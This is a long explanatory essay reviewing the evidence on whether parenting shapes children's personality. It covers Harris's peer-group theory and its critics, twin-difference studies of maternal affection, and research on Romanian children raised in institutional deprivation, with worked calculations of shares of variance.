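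Collins and colleagues also describe experiments with rhesus monkeys, some of which are born unusually nervous. Researchers gave nervous infants to calm foster mothers for six months, then moved the infants into a large group, where they rose to the top of the hierarchy. Nervous infants raised by nervous mothers coped badly in the same situation. The mothers' influence carried over to a new setting, which Harris's rule would not predict if it applied to monkeys. However, a monkey's first six months cover far more of its development than a human baby's do.

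Harris conceded that children fall back on what they learned at home when a situation is new to them, which makes her idea harder to test. Grazyna Kochanska had found that four- and five-year-olds left alone in a laboratory were less likely to cheat at a game if their mothers' style of discipline suited their temperament. Harris said this was to be expected, because the laboratory was unfamiliar and the mother was nearby. By this reasoning, only behavior in familiar places such as school can count against her idea.

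Later evidence from schools is mixed. The shared environment has a modest effect on teachers' ratings of adolescents, which suggests that something siblings have in common affects their behavior at school. It may be their parents, but siblings also share a neighborhood and often some friends.

### Learning from other children

Harris proposed group socialization theory to explain what happens outside the home. By socialization she meant how children learn to behave acceptably in their society. She argued that they can't learn this by copying their parents, because a child who acts like an adult seems rude or odd. In her account, children first work out what kind of person they are, such as a girl rather than a boy or an adult, and then adopt the behavior of others of that kind.

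Harris told Workman that "peer group" had been a misleading term and that she should have written "social category". Many readers had taken her theory to be about friends, but a girl can pick up the norms of girls her age even if the girls she knows reject her.

Harris's favorite evidence was language, because genes have no influence on whether someone speaks Polish or English. In her prize speech, she described a boy she called Joseph, who moved from Poland to rural Missouri at seven and a half. Nobody else in the area spoke Polish, and his school had no special English classes. Within about two years he spoke English without a Polish accent, although he still spoke Polish with his parents.

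In Hawaii, the linguist Derek Bickerton interviewed adults whose parents had immigrated from many countries around 1900. The immigrants communicated in a pidgin, a simplified mixture of languages. Their children grew up speaking a creole, a full language, with no trace of their parents' accents. The children can't have learned the creole from adults, because the adults didn't speak it.

Simon Baron-Cohen and Ruth Staunton studied children and young adults with autism in England whose mothers spoke English with a foreign accent. They found that 83 percent had kept their mother's accent, while their siblings without autism had not. The researchers thought the autistic children lacked the usual drive to identify with their peers. Harris noted that children lose a home language only if few others in the community speak it and they start learning the local language before puberty.

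According to Harris, people overlook the influence of other children because most children grow up among families like their own. In such places, parents as a group pass their culture to children as a group, and each child ends up resembling its own parents. She gave Kagan the example of upper-class British boys who were raised by nannies and left for boarding school at eight. They saw little of their fathers but still turned out much like them.

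Other children can influence a child's language more than parents do, but it is less certain whether this extends to other behavior. In the Robbers Cave experiment, researchers divided 22 very similar boys at a summer camp into two groups. One group came to see itself as tough and the other as pious, and the two were soon fighting. Another study followed schoolchildren who moved between cliques. Those who left a hard-working clique for an idle one began to care less about schoolwork, and those who moved the other way began to care more. But children who are already losing interest in school may change friends for that reason.

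*Genes, Parents, and Peers* (Vandell and Harris, 2000), which includes Harris's reply to Vandell, shows how much the two agreed on. Vandell concluded that the evidence fits a model in which parents, peers and others all socialize children. Harris agreed that many people influence a child, but thought each person's influence was limited to their own domain.

### Do peers shape personality?

Children become more alike when they pick up their classmates' speech, whereas personality is about how people differ. Kagan told Harris that he knew of no study showing that peers affect major personality traits. He thought peers influence clothes, musical taste and dialect, and have little influence before a child is six or seven. He also mentioned Warsaw, where the authorities housed families of different social standing in the same buildings after the Second World War. The children shared playgrounds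 and schools but still differed widely in ability, in line with their families' values. Harris's own criticism of parenting research suggests that genes could explain that result too.

Collins and colleagues also argued that teenagers resemble their friends mostly because they choose friends like themselves. They added that friends tend to influence everyday behavior and passing attitudes, and that this influence changes when friendships change. Parents also steer children toward some friends and away from others, and teenagers with authoritative parents are better at resisting pressure to misbehave. The first two points are serious problems for the claim that peers shape adult personality. Harris's usual objection applies to the evidence about parents, since parents who handle teenagers well may also pass on genes for self-control.

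Vandell thought it surprising that Harris made so little use of research on peers. Harris replied that most of it, like research on parents, did not control for genes.

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts Harris's view of parents but raises a more fundamental objection. In *Harris' Major Malfunction*, he argues that the evidence against parental influence is also evidence against peer influence. Parents decide where a family lives, so they largely determine which other children their own children meet. Behavioral geneticists count any resemblance this produces as shared environment. For example, Korean children an agency placed with rich American families mostly grew up among rich classmates, while those placed with less wealthy families did not. If peers had large effects, the home would appear to have large effects too, even if the parents did nothing.

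The strength of this argument depends on how similar siblings' peer groups are. Let P be the share of variance in a trait that is due to differences between peer groups, and let g be the correlation between two siblings' peer groups. Peers then contribute gP to the shared environment, C. If C is 0.05 and g is 0.5, P can be at most 0.10. If g were only 0.1, P could be as high as 0.50. But siblings who live on the same street and attend the same school probably have more similar peer groups than that, and twins in the same class have nearly identical ones. Harris's remark about social categories makes the problem worse for her, because two brothers close in age belong to the same category even if they share no friends.

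Caplan doesn't dispute her examples of immigrants, but he thinks they involve larger differences than those among the families in twin and adoption studies. Growing up in America instead of Korea determined which language the adopted children spoke, but which American suburb they grew up in made little difference to how they turned out.

Peers probably do affect some of the outcomes in which siblings are alike. Rowe found that siblings were more alike in delinquency if they were close in age and spent a lot of time together, which suggests they had the same friends. The large shared-environment effect on the Korean adoptees' drinking may have a similar cause.

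### Status within the group

Caplan's argument applies to peer influences that make siblings alike. Harris, however, attributed personality differences mainly to what happens within a group. Some children rank higher than others, and each may become known for something, such as being funny or clever. Even identical twins in the same class can differ in these ways. If one becomes a leader and the other a follower, the effect counts as nonshared environment.

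Harris later decided that her first book had explained only how children become alike. In *No Two Alike* (2006) she proposed that three separate mental systems guide social development. The relationship system keeps track of particular people, such as a mother or a friend. The socialization system averages over a category of people to find out how its members behave. The status system, she told Lehrer, helps children compete by working out what they are good at. She used this system to explain why children who follow the same norms still develop different personalities.

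In her reply to Vandell, Harris called this account of personality the most speculative part of her theory. She had only anecdotes to suggest that reputations among classmates have lasting effects. For status, her best evidence was a 1957 study that compared boys who matured early with boys who matured late. Boys who mature late are smaller than their classmates for a time, and small boys tend to have low status. By adulthood the two groups were almost the same height, but those who had matured early were more dominant and relaxed, while those who had matured late were more impulsive and touchy. This fits her theory, but the genes and hormones that delay growth might also affect personality directly.

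Catherine Bagwell and colleagues followed children into adulthood and found that acceptance or rejection by their peer group predicted how well their lives were going overall, whereas having had a close friend did not. Harris welcomed the distinction between groups and friends but admitted that such studies can rarely show whether rejection causes later problems or whether children who already show signs of those problems get rejected.

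If status has lasting effects, they probably begin fairly late, since most early differences between identical twins fade. A child's rank in kindergarten is therefore unlikely to have a permanent effect. Rank at fifteen might, but so might a first job or a marriage.

Caplan thinks *No Two Alike* failed to explain why identical twins raised together differ so much, and suspects the differences are the combined effect of many small influences. Turkheimer reached a similar conclusion about the nonshared environment. To test Harris's explanation, researchers would need to record identical twins' status among their classmates before the twins clearly differ in personality. Years later, they would check whether the higher-status twin had become the more confident adult.

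## Identical twins whose mothers treated them differently

Twin and adoption studies can find almost no effect of the shared environment, C, even if parents affect their children, because C leaves out the effects of whatever parents do differently with each child. If a mother is warmer to one twin and this makes that twin more agreeable, the twins become less alike, so the twin formulas count the effect of her parenting as nonshared environment, E.

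Most parenting contributes to both C and E. Let P be the share of variance in a trait due to differences in parenting, and let q be the correlation between the parenting that two siblings receive. If parenting doesn't depend on the children's genes, it adds qP to C and (1 − q)P to E. Parenting would contribute only to C if parents treated their children exactly alike (q = 1), and only to E if they treated them as differently as two unrelated families would (q = 0). In the second case, a study that looked only at C would miss the effect of parenting.

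### The gloomy prospect

In their 1987 article *Why are children in the same family so different from one another?*, Plomin and Denise Daniels asked what the nonshared environment consists of. The journal printed 32 commentaries with the article, and none of them disputed that siblings are very different. Plomin and Daniels suggested looking for systematic causes, such as parents, teachers and friends. To show that parenting is a cause, researchers would have to find that parents treat siblings differently and that these differences correlate with differences in how the siblings turn out. The correlation would also have to remain after controlling for genes, since parents may be responding to genetic differences between their children.

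They also mentioned the "gloomy prospect" that the important events might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous". They set it aside because it would probably be a dead end for research.

Turkheimer and Waldron's (2000) review, *Nonshared environment*, tested the more hopeful view and found that measured differences in siblings' experiences typically explained less than 2 percent of the variance. "The gloomy prospect is true," Turkheimer concluded. He expected researchers to keep finding small links between particular experiences and outcomes, but thought the links would change unpredictably from one study to the next and never add up to a theory.

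Plomin has since largely come to agree. In *Nonshared environment*, a later paper with the same main title, Plomin (2024) reports that after three decades of research, measured experiences predict only 1 to 2 percent of the variance in psychopathology, meaning mental disorders and their symptoms. One study of 4,000 twin pairs combined parents' ratings of many features of the children's surroundings from preschool to adolescence. Together, these ratings predicted 0.2 percent of the nonshared variance in the behavior problems the twins reported at age 21.

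Studies that do find a link between unequal parenting and differences in twins' behavior often have one person rate both. Nikstat and Riemann argue in *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* that unequal parenting helps explain why identical twins differ in problem behavior. According to Plomin, the link disappears when different people rate the two.

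Some differences may have no outside cause. The Amazon molly, a fish, reproduces asexually, so its offspring are genetically identical, and they need no care from their mother. Laskowski and colleagues raised each fish alone in an identical tank. The fish differed in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted their speed ten weeks later. If human development is similarly noisy, part of E is unrelated to how anyone treats a child.

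### The British twin study

*Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a twin-difference design, comparing identical twins raised together whose parents treated them differently. The twins share genes, parents, income and neighborhood, so none of these can explain why the twin who received more affection turned out differently.

The sample was 1,116 pairs of same-sex British twins, 56 percent of them identical. Their neighborhoods ranged from wealthy to poor in roughly the national proportions. When the twins were 5, and again at 10, an interviewer asked each mother to talk for five minutes about each child. Two raters who knew nothing else about the families scored the recordings for warmth and for dissatisfaction. A mother who called her daughter "my ray of sunshine" would score high on warmth, and one who said "I wish I had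 never had her" would score high on dissatisfaction. The researchers combined these scores into one measure of affection. It correlated at 0.53 between identical twins, so many mothers spoke quite differently about two genetically identical children.

When the twins were 18, a different interviewer visited each one and rated the twin on 27 adjectives, such as "curious", "diligent" and "rude". The interviewers had no information from the earlier visits. This avoids the bias of a single rater, such as a mother who prefers one twin and might also describe that twin's personality more favorably years later.

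The table shows how many standard deviations a trait rises with each standard deviation of extra affection, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Trait at 18 | Whole cohort | Within fraternal pairs | Within identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.31) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) |
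| Extraversion | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.23) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.23) | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 (−0.13 to −0.03) | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.08) |

In the whole cohort, affection predicted all five traits. Within identical pairs, its associations with openness and conscientiousness were at most half as large, and those with extraversion and neuroticism were no longer significant. An ordinary study of one child per family would have greatly overestimated the effect of affection, because its estimate would have included the effects of genes and of everything else that differs between families.

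With five traits to test, a significance threshold of 0.01 is more appropriate than the usual 0.05. Judging by the confidence intervals for the three remaining results, conscientiousness meets this threshold, agreeableness is borderline and openness misses it. Wertz and colleagues describe the agreeableness result as significant in both kinds of twins, but their interval for fraternal twins just includes zero.

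On the other hand, measurement error shrinks the estimates more within pairs than in the whole cohort. Suppose a fifth of the variance in affection scores is random error. The coefficient in the whole cohort would then be 80 percent of its true size. Only 47 percent of the variance in affection lies within identical pairs, so if error accounts for 20 of those 47 points, the within-pair coefficient would be 57 percent of its true size. Correcting for this error would raise the coefficient for conscientiousness from 0.26 to about 0.33 in the whole cohort, and from 0.13 to about 0.23 within identical pairs.

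### From a coefficient to a share of variance

Squaring the whole-cohort coefficient for conscientiousness, 0.26, gives 0.068. A conventional study would report that affection explains almost 7 percent of the variance. The within-pair coefficient needs one more step, because it describes only the affection that one twin received and the other did not. Such differences make up 1 − 0.53, or 0.47, of the variance in affection, so they account for

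0.13² × 0.47 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent of the total variance in conscientiousness.

Unequal affection explains a larger share of the nonshared variance than of the total variance. Identical twins correlated at most 0.53 on any trait, so the nonshared environment accounts for at least 47 percent of the variance in conscientiousness. Unequal affection therefore explains at most 1.7 percent (0.008 / 0.47) of the nonshared variance in that trait.

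If affection has the same effect when a mother gives it equally to both twins, it accounts for 0.13², or 1.7 percent, of the total variance. This equals the previous figure because the two 0.47s in that calculation cancel out, but the new figure is a share of all the differences between people, including those between families. The interval around the coefficient gives a range of 0.2 to 4.8 percent.

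An effect this small also fits Loehlin and Nichols's finding that identical twins were hardly more alike if their parents treated them alike. If every mother in the British study had been equally affectionate to both twins, the correlation between identical twins' conscientiousness would have risen by only about 0.008, which is too little to detect in a sample of 850 pairs.

Wertz and colleagues think their findings count against the gloomy prospect because they have identified one nonshared influence that is not random. They are right if the effect is causal, but its size is in line with the less than 2 percent that Turkheimer and Waldron reported. Wertz and colleagues compare such influences to gene variants, which each explain very little but together explain a lot. The comparison may not work for parenting, because warm parents also tend to be patient and attentive, so the effects of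 these qualities overlap and would not simply add up. In the study of 4,000 twin pairs, many measures combined still predicted almost nothing.

Wertz and colleagues also argue that small effects can matter across a whole population. If a program made mothers half a standard deviation more affectionate, which would be a considerable success, and the effect on their children lasted, the children's conscientiousness would rise by about 0.065 standard deviations. That would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

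### Maltreatment, other raters and later support

Sandra Scarr, whose adoption studies had found little effect of the home, argued in 1992 that parenting matters only when it is extremely bad. Wertz and colleagues tested this with records of physical and sexual maltreatment up to age 12. About a fifth of the children had probably or definitely been maltreated. The table lists the coefficients within identical twin pairs from this test and the other checks.

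| Check | Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Ratings by family, mostly mothers and co-twins | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for maltreatment | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Without families where maltreatment occurred | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.12 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Adjusted for behavioral and emotional problems at 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
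| Adjusted for family support at 18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Excluding the 147 families where maltreatment had occurred changed the results, although adjusting for maltreatment had not. The estimate for openness hardly changed and lost significance mainly because the sample was smaller. The estimate for agreeableness fell by almost half, so the original result may have depended partly on homes outside the normal range of parenting. Only conscientiousness remained significant, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23, so the study's evidence against Scarr is limited to that trait.

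The larger coefficients from family members' ratings are less trustworthy than those from the interviewers' ratings, because many of the family ratings came from the same mothers whose affection the study had measured. But the interviewers met each twin only briefly, and their ratings correlated with the family's at only 0.23 to 0.37.

The researchers adjusted for family support at 18 to test whether childhood affection had a lasting effect or whether the twins were responding to how their families treated them at that age. The results barely changed. However, the twins rated that support themselves, and the study did not adjust for how their mothers treated them from 11 to 17. A mother who preferred one twin at 10 probably still did at 14, so the effect may come partly from those later years.

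Eighteen is also too early to tell whether an effect lasts into adulthood, because many people that age still live with their parents. Plomin and Kawakami (2025) argue in *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* that the shared environment stops influencing cognitive abilities after young people leave home. Testing the British twins' personalities again at 30 would be much more informative.

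### Do mothers respond to the twins they have?

A mother may be warmer to one twin because that twin is easier to like. Byrnes thinks this is the obvious explanation for such results. He imagines parents who let their children watch television with them in the evening if they sit quietly, and send them to their rooms if they jump on the couch. The rules are the same for everyone, but one child is always in trouble and the other never is. An observer would conclude that the parents treat the two very differently.

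Comparing identical twins removes the part of this problem that comes from genes. But identical twins differ by chance from early on, as the fish did, and parents can respond to those differences too.

Parents respond to their children's characteristics. Maravilla, Lyding and colleagues (2026), in *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, filmed parents, nearly all mothers, teaching a card game to their seven-year-old twins. The children's genes accounted for 51 percent of the variance in how intrusive the parent was toward them, and for 34 percent of the variance in hostility toward girls but 6 percent toward boys. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis by Avinun and Knafo, which found that children's genes account for 23 percent of the variance in the parenting they receive. Parents who react to genetic differences between their children presumably react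 to other differences too.

Wertz and colleagues found that, within identical pairs, the twin with more behavioral and emotional problems at age 5 received less affection. Adjusting for those problems hardly changed the results, however. The researchers had also planned to adjust for the twins' early temperament, but differences in temperament were unrelated to differences in affection within identical pairs.

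These checks count against Byrnes's explanation without ruling it out. The problem scales measured things like fighting, frequent crying and worrying, which reveal little about whether a child is curious or helpful. The affection measure also depends on what the child is like. One of the researchers' examples of a warm remark includes "she is so happy", which describes the daughter as well as the mother's feelings. A helpful and curious ten-year-old gives a mother more to praise, and may still be helpful and curious at 18. The researchers adjusted for problems at 5 but not for personality at 10, so the later affection scores could partly reflect traits the twins already had.

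### Following parents and children over time

Researchers can investigate whether parenting influences personality or the reverse by measuring both repeatedly and seeing which changes first. *Longitudinal Associations Between Parenting and Child Big Five Personality Traits* (Ayoub, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) followed 3,880 German pupils from fifth to eighth grade, starting at about age 11. Parents reported how involved they were with the child's school, how much structure they imposed (such as fixed times for homework), how often they took the child to museums or concerts, and which qualities they thought a family should teach. The pupils rated their own personalities.

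The researchers tested whether parenting at the start predicted later changes in personality, whether personality at the start predicted later changes in parenting, and whether the two changed together. They mostly found no relation, especially between changes in parenting and changes in personality. The links they did find were about as small as those between personality and birth order or family status.

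This study did not control for genes, but genetic influences would more likely have created links than hidden them. The null results are therefore good evidence against large effects of these four kinds of parenting on children of that age. They don't contradict the British findings, because warmth was not one of the four.

Ayoub and colleagues review earlier studies of warmth, which had mixed results. Van den Akker and colleagues followed 400 to 500 children from age 8½ to 10½. When parents became warmer, their children tended to become more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open. But Baardstu and colleagues found that parents' warmth when children were 8½ did not significantly predict agreeableness at 16½. Their study is closer to the British one in the ages it covers, but its result is the opposite.

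### Why gains from parenting programs may fade

Randomized trials of parenting programs are a stronger test, because the children's genes and behavior can't influence which parents receive the training. Wertz and colleagues report that such programs have improved children's personality traits, including conscientiousness. The economists James Heckman and Stefano Mosso expect these gains to last, but few trials have followed the children into adulthood.

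The gains may not last, because the effects of interventions commonly shrink or disappear over time, which researchers call fade-out. Parenting programs can reduce children's symptoms of anxiety and depression, but the evidence on their longer-term effects is mixed. Wertz and colleagues cover these trials only briefly, and the trials they cite do not show whether better parenting changes adult personality.

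The twin data also give reason to expect fade-out. Tucker-Drob and Briley found that whatever makes identical twins differ in early childhood has mostly worn off by adolescence. A program that makes one five-year-old more conscientious than an otherwise identical child creates a difference of the same kind. Its effect might last longer if the parents kept up their new habits, or if the child's early gains led to lasting advantages such as a better education.

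### Byrnes's rejoinder

Some people explain the low estimates of C by suggesting that parents have large effects that are hidden in E. Byrnes accepts that parents treat their children differently but doesn't think this can hide a strong effect. Nearly all parents want all their children to be happy and healthy and to avoid depression and drug addiction, but some have much more patience and skill than others. A parent who is good at helping one child is probably better than average at helping the next, even if the two need different things, and a drunk and neglectful parent will probably raise both badly. So if good parenting had a strong effect, siblings should resemble each other in how well they turn out, and this resemblance would show up in C.

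Education is some evidence for this reasoning. Parents tend to want it for all their children, and the shared environment has a lasting effect on how far people go in school. Schools and neighborhoods may explain some of this effect, but the effects of parents' efforts evidently don't all have to be counted in E, the nonshared environment, just because each child gets different help.

The limit that the argument places on parenting's effect on personality depends on q, the correlation between the parenting that siblings receive. Since parenting adds qP to C, P can be at most C/q. In research that Plomin has summarized, q was about 0.70 according to parents and about 0.20 according to outside observers. The table shows the largest share of variance that parenting could explain at each value of q.

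| Similarity of parenting (q) | Limit on P if C is 0.05 | Limit on P if C is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, parents' reports | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.53, affection toward identical British twins | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.20, observers' ratings | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row would leave room for a large effect of parenting, but random error makes its q look lower than it is, because observers usually watch a family only briefly and a parent's behavior on one afternoon is a poor guide to years of upbringing. In the middle row, q is too high, because identical twins draw similar affection partly through their identical genes, and the twin model counts the effects of that similarity as genetic. If this accounts for 0.23 of the 0.53, as the meta-analysis of parenting would suggest, q falls to 0.30 and the two limits rise to 0.17 and 0.33. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong against the idea that parenting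 explains most of E, but it does not exclude a moderate effect.

The argument also assumes that good parenting helps most children in the same way. A father who pushes his children to socialize may help a confident son and overwhelm a shy one. His parenting would then affect both without making them alike. Byrnes asks whether an unpredictable effect is any different, in practice, from no effect. The distinction matters little to parents deciding how to behave, but it matters a great deal to an adult trying to understand where a particular fear came from, because the father may have caused it.

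But the British study can't support the idea of large effects that cancel out between siblings. It found that affection was associated with higher conscientiousness on average. Mothers who are warm to one twin tend to be warm to the other, so an effect that works in the same direction for most children must also make siblings more alike. A coefficient of 0.13 would add less than one percentage point to C, which existing twin and adoption studies could easily miss. A coefficient four times as large would add 8 to 14 points, which is about the most those studies could allow, or more.

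## Children raised in severe deprivation

Twin and adoption studies include almost no children who spent their first years without a parent or anyone in a parent's place. Many such children lived in Romanian state institutions in the 1980s, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Studies that followed them after his fall in 1989 provide some of the best evidence that a bad enough start has lasting effects. They also help show how far the findings about ordinary homes extend.

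### Romanian children adopted in Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children who came to Britain for adoption between 1990 and 1992, aged two weeks to 43 months. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) describe institutions with very poor hygiene, too little food, hardly any individual care and little mental stimulation. The adoptive families were mostly well-off and stable, and only one adoption broke down.

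The researchers compared three groups. Of the Romanian children, 98 had spent more than six months in an institution. The other 67 had spent less than six months in one, including 21 who came straight from their own families. The comparison group was 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation.

Parents who neglect a child at home have usually also passed on their genes to that child, and the neglect often continues for years. The Romanian children's deprivation ended on a known date, and how long it lasted depended largely on when the regime fell. The two Romanian groups did not differ significantly in birthweight or in the few gene variants the researchers tested. By some estimates, infections killed 40 percent of the children in the institutions each winter, so those who survived a long stay may have been unusually robust.

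About three-quarters of each group took part again at ages 22 to 25. The table shows some of the results. The figures for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) come from *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2016). The average numbers of anxiety and depression symptoms come from *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* (Golm, Maughan and colleagues, 2020).

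| Outcome in young adulthood | British adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met criteria for ADHD | 3% | 5% | 29% |
| Anxiety and depression symptoms, parents' ratings | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Anxiety and depression symptoms, own ratings | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Used mental health services at 15–23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

None of the differences between the first two groups is statistically significant, but the groups are small and the gap in service use may be real. The adoptees with more than six months of deprivation did much worse.

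They were also far more likely to show disinhibited social engagement, which means being too friendly with strangers, asking them intrusive questions and not noticing social boundaries. In an institution this behavior may have won a child some attention from the staff. As young adults, 35 percent of this group still showed it, compared with 6 percent of the British adoptees, though psychiatrists had thought it was limited to childhood. Symptoms of autism persisted too.

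Other effects changed with age. Many of these children had an IQ below 80 at age six, but by adulthood such scores were no more common than in the other groups. Smaller deficits could remain, since the measure counts only scores below 80. Emotional problems were no more common than in the other groups at age six, but were three to four times as common by adulthood.

Golm and colleagues tried to explain this late rise with a model in which deprivation led to attention and social problems by age six, which led to unemployment and poor friendships at 19 to 24, which led to anxiety and depression. If the model is right, a job or a close friend in adulthood might have prevented some of the emotional harm. However, they measured work and friendships during the same years that symptoms were increasing, and depression can also lead people to lose jobs and friends.

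About a fifth of the people who had spent more than six months in an institution (fifteen people) showed none of the main problems at any age, despite the severe deprivation.

### A randomized trial in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King et al., 2023) combined its results up to ages 16 to 18.

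The trial enrolled 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions. The researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half to foster care and half to care as usual. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the team recruited 56 families and gave them regular support from social workers. Child protection authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and no child stayed in an institution solely because of the study.

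The two groups' lives became more similar over the years. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in care as usual had moved to a family, and more than half of the foster children had left their first foster family. King and colleagues still analyzed every child in the group assigned by the draw. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of being offered a family early, and probably understate the difference between growing up in a family and in an institution.

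| Outcome | Effect of foster care, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Reactive attachment (rarely seeking comfort from anyone) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Externalizing problems, such as aggression | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
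| ADHD symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

The result for ADHD agrees with the British study, in which attention problems persisted despite years in a good home. The foster children were almost two years old on average when they joined their families, which may have been too late to prevent such problems.

Most of the benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, whereas the benefits of other interventions often fade. However, a foster family is a far bigger change than a parenting course. King and colleagues add that early foster care may have led to later good experiences, which then sustained the benefits. They also warn that foster parents may describe their children more favorably than institution staff do. IQ tests don't depend on these descriptions, and in early adulthood the foster-care group still scored 9 points higher on average.

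Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, describes a recent study from the trial in which the foster-care group coped better with the demands of everyday life, and the quality of their care partly explained the difference. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that, at an average age of 22.6, those assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those assigned to care as usual.

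### Which outcomes are personality traits?

Most of these outcomes, such as IQ, unemployment and symptoms of autism or ADHD, are not personality traits. Disinhibited social engagement looks a little like extraversion, but extraverts can usually tell when a stranger wants to be left alone.

Anxiety and depression are closer to personality, because they are part of neuroticism. In the British study, the adoptees who had experienced long deprivation had more symptoms than the British adoptees, by about 0.8 standard deviations in their parents' ratings and 0.6 in their own. But the questionnaire covered only the past four weeks, so it measured a current state more than a lasting disposition.

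The Bucharest trial also measured irritability and callousness, which resemble personality traits. Irritability is close to the emotional volatility in neuroticism, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that foster care reduced it at age 16. Callousness is roughly the opposite of the compassion in agreeableness. According to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, average scores at age 12 did not differ significantly between children in foster care and those in care as usual, but children in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cutoff for high callousness. Foster care may have prevented a few extreme cases without changing most children, but the ratio is very uncertain because it is based on so few children.

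Studies that measure the Big Five directly have weaker designs. *Mechanisms of childhood trauma* describes a Dutch study of 2,974 adults in which those who reported childhood trauma, especially emotional neglect and abuse, were higher in neuroticism and openness and lower in the other three traits. *Sensitization or inoculation* found that early adversity predicted neuroticism in two American samples, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.18. These studies do not separate the effect of adversity from that of genes, and anxious people may remember their childhoods as worse than they were. The evidence that severe deprivation changes adult personality is therefore good for anxiety and depression, suggestive for irritability and callousness, and weak for the other traits.

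### Large effects and small shares of variance

Such effects can coexist with a shared environment (C) near zero because C depends on both how common an experience is and how much it changes people.

Suppose a fraction p of the population has some experience, and it raises a trait by d standard deviations. The population mean then rises by pd. People who had the experience are on average (1 − p)d above the new mean, and everyone else is on average pd below it. The variance this adds is the average of the squared distances:

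p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d².

If 1 percent of people have an experience that shifts a trait by one standard deviation, the added variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1² = 0.0099, or about 1 percent. The experience would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but it would explain almost none of the differences in the population.

The next table gives the share of the total variance, which is the added variance divided by 1 plus the added variance.

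| People who have the experience | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An influence that reaches everyone equally explains none of the variation between people, however large its effect. The basic care that almost every child in a twin study receives is therefore in the bottom rows, while being raised in a Romanian institution is in the top row. If both children in a home have the experience, its whole share of the variance counts toward C, but twin and adoption studies are far too imprecise to detect a C of 0.01. Adoption agencies also screen homes, which makes harmful ones even rarer in adoption samples.

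The Romanian adoptees illustrate the same point. Among the young adults whose parents rated their emotional symptoms, 42 percent had spent more than six months in an institution, and their symptom scores were about 0.65 standard deviations higher than those of the rest of the sample. Long deprivation accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in that sample. In a country where one child in a thousand had been deprived for that long, the same difference would account for 0.04 percent.

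Even a common experience with a worthwhile effect can explain little of the variance in a trait. The Bucharest study assigned half of its children to foster care, the proportion at which an effect of a given size explains the most variance. Even so, foster care's effect of 0.39 on IQ accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in IQ among these children, and its effect of 0.22 on internalizing problems accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in those problems.

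Byrnes points out that the same reasoning applies to unusually good parenting. He gives the example of David Burns, a well-known therapist who says he can often cure stubborn depression in a single session. A child adopted and raised by Burns might learn to manage emotions well enough to avoid depression as an adult. Twin and adoption studies can't test this, because hardly any parents have such skills.

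### Scarr, Baumrind and the normal range

Scarr's 1992 argument, first made in a presidential address to child development researchers, already allowed for harm from extreme deprivation. She thought human children had evolved to develop normally in a wide range of surroundings and that they seek out experiences that suit their genes. In her view, ordinary "good enough" homes are therefore interchangeable, and parents who do much more than necessary get no better results than those who do enough. But a violent or neglectful home can still do damage, so she would have predicted the Romanian findings.

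Diana Baumrind, the psychologist who introduced the idea of authoritative parenting, replied in 1993 that the average home is not good enough. She argued that homes free of abuse and poverty still differ in how well they help children develop. But she relied largely on studies linking parenting to how children turned out, and most of these could not separate the effects of parenting from those of genes. She also feared that parents who believed Scarr would take less responsibility for their children. That may be a reason for researchers to present Scarr's claim carefully, but it is not evidence against the claim.

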